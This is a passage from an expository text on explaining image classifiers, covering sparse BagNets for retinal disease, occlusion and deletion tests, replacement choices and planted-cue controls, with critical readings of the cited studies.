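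Researchers have tried this mainly on images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, which is called diabetic retinopathy. The early signs are small and scattered: bulges in the vessels (microaneurysms), spots of bleeding (haemorrhages) and fatty deposits (exudates). Ophthalmologists can mark these lesions on a photograph, and researchers can then compare an evidence map with the marks.

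Ordinary class activation maps are too coarse for the smallest lesions. Gondal, Köhler and colleagues used a network with a fairly fine grid of 32 by 32 cells in *Weakly-Supervised Localization of Diabetic Retinopathy Lesions in Retinal Fundus Images* (2017). By their stricter criterion, its maps located 72% of haemorrhages but only 21% of small red dots, which are often one or two pixels wide. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches processes just 0.4% of a 512-pixel photograph at a time.

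### A penalty on the evidence map

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found that an ordinary BagNet trained on retinal photographs produced cluttered maps, with many positive and negative scores in places of no clinical interest. They therefore added the size of the scores to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |s_c(i,j)|$$

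Suppose one map has a score of 6 in a single patch and 0 everywhere else, while another has +1 in 20 patches and −1 in 14. Both sum to 6, so they give the same logit, but the penalty is $6\lambda$ for the first and $34\lambda$ for the second. The penalty discourages scores that cancel out. It doesn't favour concentrated evidence as such, because a score of 1 in each of six patches also gives a penalty of $6\lambda$.

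It also does not remove the need to compare the maps of the two classes, because a patch that scores 6 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy" incurs the same penalty as one that scores 0 and −6.

An ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test photographs. Djoumessi and colleagues computed the *lesion precision* of each map, the share of positively scored patches that contained a marked lesion. Lesion precision was 22% for the plain BagNet and 79% for the sparse one.

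When they trained the sparse BagNet to grade the disease on a five-step scale, it never recognised severe retinopathy, the second-highest grade, and classified 95% of these cases as moderate. They suggest that the network was not designed for the larger lesions in the late grades. In a later paper, the same group attributes the failure to the small number of late-stage photographs in the training set. But the plain BagNet, with the same patch size and training photographs, graded 52% of severe cases correctly, so the sparsity penalty must cause much of the failure.

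### Comparing patches with learned examples

A sparse map leaves people to work out what the highlighted patches have in common. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) introduced Proto-BagNet in *This actually looks like that*. It compares each patch with a few learned examples, or *prototypes*. They trained it to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

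The network has five prototypes for scans with drusen and five for healthy scans. Each is a vector of channel values. If $d$ is the squared distance between a prototype and the vector in a cell, their similarity is

$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 10. For each prototype, the network averages the five highest similarities in the scan and counts the result only towards that prototype's class. The training procedure replaces every prototype with the nearest vector from a training scan, so each one corresponds to a 33-pixel patch that people can look at, whereas with a ResNet-50 it would correspond to almost the entire retina.

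An ophthalmologist who saw the five drusen prototypes without their surroundings could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen". On 40 marked scans, 84% of the patches that best matched these prototypes contained drusen. Covering everything except the matched patches had almost no effect on how well the network separated diseased from healthy scans. This mostly follows from the design, since only the best matches count, but it does show that the covers didn't create misleading new matches. When Djoumessi and colleagues also covered the patches that matched a drusen prototype, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average.

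### What attention changes

Some lesions are larger than a 33-pixel patch, so in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) inserted an attention stage between the convolutional network and the evidence map. Attention replaces each cell's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors in a surrounding window, with weights that depend on the cells' content.

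As a result, a score no longer depends on only one patch. Suppose patch A contains a haemorrhage and patch B, a few cells away, contains nothing unusual. If B's new vector is 70% A and 30% B, B may get a high score because of the haemorrhage in A. The scores still average exactly to the logit, but B's score is no longer evidence about B's pixels.

In the BagNet version, the window is ten cells wide and neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so a score can depend on a region at least $9 \times 8 + 33 = 105$ pixels wide, with about ten times the area of a single 33-pixel patch. A parallel attention step works at half the resolution, and if its window is also ten cells wide, the region grows to about 185 pixels. Djoumessi and colleagues call the maps faithful, and the step from map to prediction is. But showing that the evidence lies under a bright cell would require the same window test as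 for ResNet-50.

They trained the hybrids to grade diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. These are the accuracies:

| Network | Retinopathy, five grades | Macular degeneration, six grades |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| BagNet-33 | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| BagNet with attention | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| BagNet with attention and sparsity penalty | 85.3% | 77.3% |
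| ResNet-50 with attention | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 with attention and sparsity penalty | 84.7% | 78.6% |

Small patches cost nothing in accuracy for retinopathy but 3.7 points for macular degeneration, and attention recovered most of the loss.

On 81 photographs with annotated retinopathy lesions, the sparse BagNet hybrid had considerably higher lesion precision than any other model, including the BagNet without attention. This suggests that attention usually keeps the evidence near its original location. The ResNet hybrid did worse, probably because its cells have large receptive fields.

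Djoumessi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches one after another and measured how far the network's confidence fell. For retinopathy, it fell most with the sparse BagNet hybrid, but for macular degeneration it fell more with the sparse ResNet hybrid than with the BagNet one. They suggest that the larger lesions in macular degeneration favour larger receptive fields, which would fit the networks' accuracies. However, they tested each map on its own network, so a network whose confidence drops more when any patches are missing would appear to have the better map. Removing random patches from the images given to each network would show how much of the difference comes from this sensitivity.

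The right penalty strength depends on the grid as well as the disease. In slides on the same hybrid, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), *A hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection*, give a $\lambda$ for retinopathy of 0.0002 with ResNet and 0.00003 with BagNet. These values aren't directly comparable, because the penalty is a sum over cells and BagNet's grid has about 14 times as many as ResNet's. The slides still list late-stage retinopathy as a problem for future work.

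### The cost in accuracy

For the largest test of a sparse BagNet, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, trained it to detect any retinopathy, however mild. The table sets its accuracy beside results from the 2023 and 2024 papers:

| Task | ResNet-50 | Plain BagNet | More readable version |
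|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | 91.4% | not reported | 90.6% (sparse) |
| Retinopathy that needs referral | 94.2% | 93.6% | 92.8% (sparse) |
| Retinopathy, five grades | 86.2% | 86.4% | 85.0% (sparse) |
| Drusen in OCT scans | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% (Proto-BagNet) |

The losses are numerically small and consist largely of missed disease. On the 498 scans in the drusen test set, Proto-BagNet made 16 errors and the plain BagNet made 6. Fifteen of Proto-BagNet's errors were scans with drusen that it classified as healthy. In the referral task, the sparse BagNet missed 25% of the patients who needed referral, compared with 19% for ResNet-50.

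Lowering the threshold for calling a photograph diseased would recover some of these cases, and the sparse BagNet's threshold could be lowered because the network raised no false alarms. This would probably not make up the whole difference, because its area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a network's scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, was also lower, at 0.937 compared with 0.960.

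The effect on accuracy also varies between hospitals and cameras. On ten outside collections of photographs, the sparse BagNet for early retinopathy ranged from 10.4 points less accurate than ResNet-50 to 8.9 points more accurate, though the collection with the largest gain had only 89 photographs.

### How far expert marks can validate a map

Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 photographs for the 2025 study, and Djoumessi and colleagues drew boxes around the highest-scoring patches. The study reports a lesion precision of 96% in the text and 94% in a table. Precision was 97% for moderate retinopathy but only 78% for mild retinopathy. Some of this difference arises because lesions are present in more patches of some photographs than others. If 5% of the patches in one photograph contain a lesion and 40% do in another, random boxes would score 5% and 40% on average. Precision is therefore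 hard to interpret without a random baseline for the same photographs. It also ignores missed lesions, so a map with a single, correct box scores 100% even if the photograph contains many other lesions.

The comparison boxes came from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based heatmap method, applied to ResNet-50. Their precision was 66% on the same photographs, but 3% on one outside collection and 0% on another. Even random boxes should occasionally hit a lesion, so the 0% may be due to a problem with how the boxes were placed as well as a poor heatmap.

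A map can match the marked lesions perfectly even if the network uses something else. In a small-patch network without attention, we know the score came from the patch, but a 33-pixel patch contains more than a microaneurysm. If microaneurysms tend to lie beside fine branches of blood vessels, a network that responded to the branches would highlight the same patches. To find out which one the network uses, we would have to paint out the lesion and leave the vessel, or the reverse.

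A correct map can also highlight areas outside the experts' marks. In the 2023 study, the ophthalmologist re-examined the few highlighted patches without a mark and decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. But the network had already singled out these patches. A fairer check would mix them with patches the network had ignored, without telling her which were which. Marks can also be incomplete by design. The sparse BagNet's lowest precision, 66%, was on a collection where experts had marked only microaneurysms and exudates.

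In other cases, the network responds to a real feature that isn't the disease. In one scan, Proto-BagNet highlighted a region where the ophthalmologist found no drusen, only a change in another layer of the retina. The map correctly showed what the network had matched, which revealed the error.

Expert marks and tests on the network can also favour different maps. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, put the same evidence layer and penalty on an ordinary ResNet-50. They divided each image into 33-pixel squares and measured lesion precision for the 15 highest-scoring ones. They then covered these squares one by one and averaged the confidence that remained, so a lower figure means that the squares mattered more:

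| Map | Retinal photographs: precision | Confidence left | OCT scans: precision | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Soft-CAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Soft-CAM, sparse | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

On OCT scans, the sparse map was best both at agreeing with the experts and at choosing squares that hurt predictions when covered. On retinal photographs, it still agreed best with the experts, but covering the squares chosen by Guided Backpropagation hurt predictions more. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the networks may use signals that clinicians don't see. The networks could also differ in how they react to covered squares, since Guided Backpropagation was applied to a separately trained ResNet-50.

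On the OCT images, Soft-CAM on ResNet-50 without a penalty had three times the precision of Grad-CAM. Without a penalty, Soft-CAM is CAM built into the network, and on the same weights its maps should differ from Grad-CAM's only in scale, a constant and the treatment of negative values. The gap shows how much precision can depend on the training run or the processing of the maps.

### Ophthalmologists working with the map

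Djoumessi and colleagues also tested whether the boxes help people. Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, judged whether photographs showed retinopathy. They did this without help, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with up to 12 boxes as well. Each task used 60 photographs, chosen so that the network was right about 75% of them:

| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
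|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy on mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Copying the network's predictions would have given 75% accuracy, so the improvement from seeing the predictions alone doesn't show that the ophthalmologists used them critically. Adding the boxes raised accuracy by another 3 points overall and 12 points on mild cases, but neither increase was statistically significant. The boxes also saved a statistically significant amount of time. If the ophthalmologists did the tasks in this order, practice probably doesn't explain all of the time saved, because they were no faster in the second task than in the first.

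When the network was wrong, its help made no significant difference to accuracy. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 15 photographs per task. The study had no condition with boxes from another heatmap or in random places, so the ophthalmologists may have been faster because the boxes showed real lesions or because any plausible box gave them a place to start.

### Other medical images

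Paschali, Naeem and colleagues had already applied the idea to microscope slides of tissue in 2019, with patches only 9 pixels wide. In *Deep Learning Under the Microscope*, they report an accuracy of 98% on images of colon tissue, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. But they had only 100 images, about 20 in each test set, so the difference is about one image per test set. On a much larger collection of lymph-node slides, the advantage was about two points. Two pathologists liked the fine detail of the maps, but the researchers did not test whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

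More recently, *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* reports that a sparse BagNet matched an opaque network at detecting a membrane that forms on the retina's surface. In a user study, its explanations agreed well with ophthalmologists' expertise. *TTE-CAM* (2026) extends the built-in maps of Soft-CAM to already trained networks.

Chest X-rays are a harder case because pneumonia can cover a large part of the lung. Soft-CAM's accuracy on them was 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With the sparsity penalty, the maps stayed inside the experts' boxes. A penalty on squared scores, which shrinks scores without forcing them to zero, gave maps that covered more of the diseased area. But hiding the 15 highest-scoring squares left at least 95% of the original confidence on average, whichever map was used to choose them. For a disease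 this widespread, even a map that matches the experts' boxes may not identify any small region that the prediction depends on.

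## Changing the image to confirm that a region matters

To find out whether a prediction depends on a region, one has to alter the region and run the same network again.

### Predicting the effect in advance

Suppose ResNet-50 classifies a photograph as "tench", and both its own evidence map and BagNet's are brightest on the angler's fingers. A test of the fingers has four steps:

1. Write down the region, the rival class, the replacement and the result that would count as support. An example is "covering the fingers will lower the lead of 'tench' over 'goldfish' by more than covering any of 99 random regions of the same size and shape".
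2. Replace the region, leave the rest of the photograph alone, and record the new lead.
3. Keep the region and replace everything else.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the random regions.

If the fingers were no different from the random regions, they would produce the largest of the 100 drops about once in 100 tests. This reasoning fails if someone looks at the drops before choosing the region. If the effects of irrelevant regions follow a bell curve, the largest of 50 is typically more than two standard deviations above the average, so a search will nearly always find a region that looks important.

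Step 3 needs a baseline of its own, because the replacement may already favour the class. Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, subtract it:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s(x^{R}) - s(x^{\varnothing})}{s(x) - s(x^{\varnothing})}$$

Here $s(x^{R})$ is again the score with only region $R$ kept, and $s(x^{\varnothing})$ is the score with everything replaced. They tried two replacements, a blurred copy of the photograph and plain black. Suppose the full photograph scores 0.90. If the blurred copy scores 0.30, and 0.75 with the fingers kept sharp, the gain is 0.75. If a black image scores 0, and 0.45 with the fingers kept, the gain is 0.50. In the blurred case, dividing 0.75 by 0.90 without first subtracting 0.30 from each would give 83%, even though the fully blurred copy already gets a third of the original score.

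### Sliding a cover across the photograph

One can also use *occlusion* to search for a region. One slides a grey square across the photograph and records how far the lead falls at each position. Each pixel's value in the resulting map is the average fall over all the squares that cover it. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, so the map takes 625 passes through the network. Because the search selects the largest falls, any region it finds still has to pass the four-step test, preferably with a different replacement.

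A grey square removes what was there but adds a grey square. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had proposed in 2008 to ask instead how a prediction would change if part of the input were unknown, and to estimate this by averaging over many possible values. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to images. Their method, *prediction difference analysis*, draws 20 replacements for each 10-by-10 patch $w$, averages the resulting probabilities of class $c$ to get $\bar p_w$, and compares this average with the original probability $p$:

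$$\text{WE}_w = \log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\bar p_w}{1-\bar p_w}$$

This quantity is the *weight of evidence*. If the replacements lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the weight is 3.2. A negative weight means the patch counted against the class. Each pixel receives the average weight of the patches that contain it.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared two ways to replace a patch of an image. The simpler one copies the patch at the same position from other photographs, which can put a red pixel in the middle of a blue sky. The other predicts plausible values from the surrounding pixels, using a Gaussian model fitted to about 25,000 patches, and it generally gave sharper maps. In a photograph of a cat, the convolutional network GoogLeNet treated the ear as evidence for "tabby cat" and much of the face as evidence against it. In a photograph of an elephant,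 the maps for three kinds of elephant looked alike when the researchers used logits. When they used probabilities, the maps showed that the ears were the deciding difference between the three.

Moving a 10-pixel patch one pixel at a time across a 224-pixel image gives 46,225 positions, and testing 20 replacements at each position takes about 925,000 forward passes through the network. Zintgraf and colleagues needed half an hour per image for AlexNet and five hours for VGG. At the 570 images per second that Brendel and Bethge measured for ResNet-50, these passes would take about 27 minutes, while the 625 grey squares would take about a second.

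The method is less suitable for large objects. The Gaussian model predicts each patch from a surrounding border only two pixels wide, so in the middle of a hand it will mostly predict more skin. The hand never disappears, so a low weight could mean either that the hand doesn't matter or that the replacements still look like a hand.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion test a ranking of all the pixels instead of a single region. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines both, following Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced them in 2018. Deletion starts with the photograph and replaces its pixels in order, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Insertion starts with the replacement image and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order. After every step, one records the score of the class:

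| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Insertion | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The area under each curve summarizes the result. With straight lines joining the points, the area is 0.31 for deletion and 0.60 for insertion. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the replacement, the way of applying it and the step size determine which images the network receives. Two areas are comparable only if all three are the same.

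A single area under the curve can also hide the part of the curve that matters. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares an occlusion map with masks that another method generates before classification. The occlusion map had a deletion area of 18.66% and an insertion area of 57.20%, and the masks did better on both. But the occlusion curves were steeper until about 20% of the pixels had changed, so the occlusion map was the better guide for a claim about a region that covers a tenth of the photograph.

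### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" is 2 points for a visible frame plus 6 points if at least one wheel is visible:

| Parts visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Frame and both wheels | 8 |
| Frame and one wheel | 8 |
| Both wheels, no frame | 6 |
| One wheel only | 6 |
| Frame only | 2 |

If the cover is just large enough to hide one wheel, placing it over either wheel leaves the score unchanged, while placing it over the frame lowers the score by 2 points. The occlusion map would therefore show the frame as the only evidence, although the wheels account for 6 of the 8 points. Prediction difference analysis would fail in the same way, since it also changes one patch at a time. A deletion curve based on the occlusion map would drop to 6 when the frame was removed first, then stay there until the second wheel was removed.

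Removing both wheels together lowers the score by 6, which shows that they matter jointly. Without a hypothesis about which parts to combine, however, finding such an effect means trying pairs, and a photograph divided into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 groups of three. The sufficiency test, which keeps one square at a time, takes only 49 passes, and in this example either wheel alone would score 6.

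The reverse happens when a network needs both wheels. Keeping only one wheel then gives no points for wheels, while removing either one loses all 6. A region can therefore fail one test and still matter, so the procedure includes both. To see which case applies, compare the effect of removing the regions together with the effects of removing each separately, as in the additivity test.

Redundancy of this kind may be common. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) found by manual inspection that many images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, contain several separate regions that can each support the right answer. Such redundancy could also explain why hiding the 15 highest-scoring squares of a chest X-ray barely affected Soft-CAM's predictions.

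### Why no method can promise the smallest region

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) turns the sufficiency test into a formal definition. Keep a set of pixels $S$ from the photograph $x$ and draw all the others at random from a reference distribution, which gives a random image $y$. The *distortion* of $S$ is the expected squared change in the score:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s(x) - s(y))^2\bigr]$$

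A set of pixels is relevant if its distortion is below a chosen limit, so that the score stays nearly constant while the other pixels vary. The most relevant pixels are those in the smallest such set, which may not be unique. For example, if random replacements never contain wheels, the frame together with either wheel has zero distortion.

The paper then proves that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. The proof concerns inputs whose values are each 0 or 1 and classifiers that are logical circuits, which neural networks of moderate size can imitate. It converts a logical formula into a classifier that has a small relevant set exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the smallest set can be so much larger that even a rough estimate of its size would show whether the formula can be satisfied. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed,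 even in the worst case, a set much better than the trivial answer of marking every pixel would therefore solve a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers all networks and images, so methods have to rely on heuristics, though some photographs may still be easy. The paper's heuristic gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. On VGG-16, it reduced the distortion fastest when only a few pixels were kept, but other methods did better when more were kept.

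A common alternative is to add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most. With 49 regions, a full ranking takes 1,225 evaluations, or twice as many if each step tests both keeping and removing each region. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster search, describes the number of evaluations as the main drawback of these methods. Checking a single region chosen in advance requires only enough random replacements to estimate its distortion.

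### What to put in the gap

The choice of replacement is probably the largest source of error in all these tests. It should remove the information in the region and leave an image that resembles the training data, but the common replacements fall short on at least one count:

| Replacement | What may remain | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Dark objects, such as tyres | Hard edges and a black shape |
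| Mean colour of the region | The overall colour | Edges and an unnaturally flat area |
| Blur | Broad shapes and colours | The look of an out-of-focus photograph |
| Random noise | The object, if the noise is weak | Fine texture |
| A patch from another photograph | Little | New objects and visible seams |
| Generated content | Anything the surroundings suggest | More of the background |

Covering a fish with a patch cut exactly to its shape leaves its outline visible, so a simpler patch that extends a little beyond the fish is safer.

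Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that which pixel matters more can depend on how the pixels are changed, even for a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9, and pixel B has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1. Setting a pixel to black lowers the score by its weight times its value, which is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by half the weight on average, which is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A matters more in the first test and B in the second. Both results are correct, because the first test measures how much each pixel contributes to the score and the second measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that pixel.

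On ResNet-50, Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 heatmap methods by deletion, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements for the deleted pixels. The ranking changed greatly with the replacement, so someone could make a favourite method win by choosing the right replacement. Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but on average 80% of its score came from images unlike those the network had learned from. Because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, the methods that restore a natural-looking picture soonest tend to score best. Its more stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that insertion measures the right thing.

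They also ran the network on images filled entirely with the replacement, and for most replacements it confidently predicted some class. This check takes a single pass through the network. If the network already scores "goldfish" above "tench" on a plain grey image, covering any part of the photograph with grey could lower the lead of "tench". Cell-level scores have the same problem, as Karjauv's example of the covered spider showed.

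#### Remedies and their costs

Image generators can fill a gap convincingly, but they use the surroundings to do it. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generator replaces either the snow or the dog with more snow. The husky score stays the same in the first case and may even rise in the second, so the test would not show that the network relies on snow.

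A more specific instruction can avoid this, such as asking for grass in place of snow. Someone then has to check every picture. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses the image editor Flux2 to remove objects from photographs of complex scenes. An automatic classifier confirmed that each object was gone, and people then checked every remaining pair of pictures. Checking by hand is practical for one disputed photograph but slow for thousands.

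*ROAD*, short for Remove And Debias, uses a simpler replacement that blends the removed pixels into their surroundings and adds a little noise. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe its score as the average difference between removing the least important and the most important pixels:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl[s(x_{\text{least},k}) - s(x_{\text{most},k})\bigr]$$

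The test removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in turn. Both images in each pair lose the same number of pixels, so comparing them cancels part of the effect of the replacement itself. ROAD takes more computation than a single masking test. Its result depends only on the order in which the pixels are ranked. Blending works best for small gaps, since the centre of a large gap has no nearby pixels to copy from.

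Another option is to retrain the network so that altered images resemble the ones it learned from. ROAR (Remove And Retrain) does this by training on images without the highest-ranked pixels. It requires a new network for each heatmap method and each share of pixels removed, and the results apply to those new networks. If the fingers are missing from all the training photographs, a retrained network may learn to use the fish, which would not show what the original network used.

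Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image tailored to each network. They adjust the phases of a synthetic image, as in MACO, to bring the values entering the last linear layer as close to zero as possible. In ResNet-50, if those values were exactly zero, only the class constants $b_c$ would remain in the logits. This replacement removed information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training images. However, it requires access to the weights and a separate optimisation for each network, and the search may not find the best image. Pasting a piece of it into a photograph also changes the piece's surroundings, so the cells there may no longer be near zero.

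None of these remedies is good enough to use alone. A sensible minimum is three replacements with different faults, such as blur, patches from other photographs and a checked generated image, with each result reported separately. If removing the fingers reduces the lead of "tench" by 4.0, 3.6 and 3.8 points, the replacements are unlikely to have caused the falls. If the falls are 4.0, 3.6 and 0.3, the generated image should be checked again, because it may contain something the network treats like fingers. If it contains nothing of that kind, the first two falls may be artefacts of the blur and the patches.

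### Random regions and randomised weights

Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, provide a good example of what a modest positive result looks like. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. The photographs were uncropped and came from four districts, so the network could have learned to recognise places instead of trees. Grad-CAM maps fell mainly on the trunk. The researchers then compared these maps and those of Grad-CAM++ with a random ranking on 200 test photographs:

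| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 |

Grad-CAM's deletion area of 0.298 is meaningful mainly in comparison with the random control, which it improved on by 0.044, or 13%. If the reported standard deviation of 0.154 describes the spread across photographs, the standard error of the average is about 0.011, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But that spread is more than three times the gap, so the average is weak evidence that Grad-CAM beat the control on any one photograph.

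Ali and colleagues attribute the small gap to evidence spread across the whole trunk. This would fit the redundancy example, since removing the best patch of bark leaves many others. The gap was larger for insertion, at 0.122, but part of it could come from the shape of the regions. If the random ranking scatters single pixels, it restores specks too small to show texture, while Grad-CAM restores a connected patch. Using the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph as the control would remove this advantage.

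The paper concludes that the network relies on bark and not on the background. The curves support only the narrower claim that the highlighted pixels matter more than random ones. High accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on the background either, because there were 10 to 40 photographs of each tree, and they were split into training and test sets by photograph, not by tree. Many test photographs therefore show a tree, and perhaps surroundings, that also appeared in the training set. Putting each trunk in front of another tree's background would test this more directly.

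The researchers also used *weight randomisation*, a control that Adebayo and colleagues introduced. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it must come from the photograph's own edges and colours, not from what the network has learned. In the bark network, randomising the classifier and the final stage made the maps almost uniform, so the maps depend on the learned weights. Passing this control is necessary but not enough, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place.

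Removal tests can use the same control. Suppose covering the fingers affects a randomised network more than covering random regions does, and by about the same ratio as in the trained network. Then the effect probably comes from the contrast between the cover and the skin.

### Planting a cue

To find out whether a procedure can detect a shortcut at all, one can train a network to use one. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, trains two small convolutional networks to tell cats from automobiles. One learned from ordinary photographs. The other learned from photographs in which every automobile had a white 5-by-5 square in the top-left corner:

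| Network | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% |

A major advantage of planted cues is that a removal test can restore the original pixels, which are a perfect replacement. Restoring them in place of the square lowered the cheating network's accuracy by 35 points and raised the ordinary network's by 3. With the square present, the cheating network's Grad-CAM map peaked inside the square for 100% of the test images, and a map of pixel gradients did so for 96%. For the ordinary network, both figures were 0%.

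On photographs without the square, the Grad-CAM map for the network that had learned the shortcut still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for pixel gradients. Birchfield counts this in favour of Grad-CAM, because it exposes the shortcut even where the cue is absent. But a bright, empty corner is puzzling to someone checking a single photograph, and covering it may change very little. Removing regions can only reveal the influence of things that are present, so if the automobile score fell because the square is missing, the informative test is to add the square and see whether the answer changes.

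Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show on a larger scale in *Feature salience* that this experiment needs the ordinary network. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, minus those held out for testing. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The watermark therefore helped distinguish dogs from cats only in the first version. The network trained on that version had an AUC of 0.92 on similar photographs, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

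Clark and colleagues then applied five heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, to photographs with and without the watermark. In all three kinds of network, pixels under a visible watermark received about twice the average importance. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while its usefulness in training explained only 2% to 3% in a comparison of the first two kinds of network. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark.

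A bright watermark in one of these heatmaps is therefore very weak evidence that the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues did not test occlusion or Grad-CAM, and Birchfield's ordinary network shows that some maps can leave an irrelevant marker unhighlighted. But covering a cue that stands out can also produce an artefact. A planted-cue control should therefore include two networks, one trained with the cue on a single class and one with it spread evenly over all classes. A reliable procedure would flag the cue in the first network but not in the second.

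*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varies the share of training images with a watermark that distinguishes zebras from horses. With 25% watermarked, the watermark ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 image segments, but its effect on accuracy was only 3.6 points. At higher shares, the rank improved only to 1.5, while the effect on accuracy grew to 50 points, at which point the network used only the watermark. A high rank therefore shows that a cue stands out from other parts of the image, but only the change in output measures how much the network depends on it.

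### Benchmarks where the evidence is known

Planted cues can also be used to test faithfulness scores. Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset by placing one of six geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so only the shape distinguishes them. Three convolutional networks and one transformer reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers made heatmaps with ten methods, measured how closely each map matched the shape, and checked which faithfulness scores agreed with that measurement.

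*Average Drop*, a widely used score, agreed least with the known shapes. It multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and measures the loss of confidence. A map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere only dims the photograph, so it scored about as well as real heatmaps on ImageNet. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a similar case in which Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, beat the best methods. ROAD gave such maps low scores. A new score, ARCC, agreed best with the known shapes. It combines ROAD with a measure of the map's stability and one that favours small maps. The preference for small maps may have helped ARCC, since many of the shapes are small. On a second benchmark, ROAD did about as well as ARCC.

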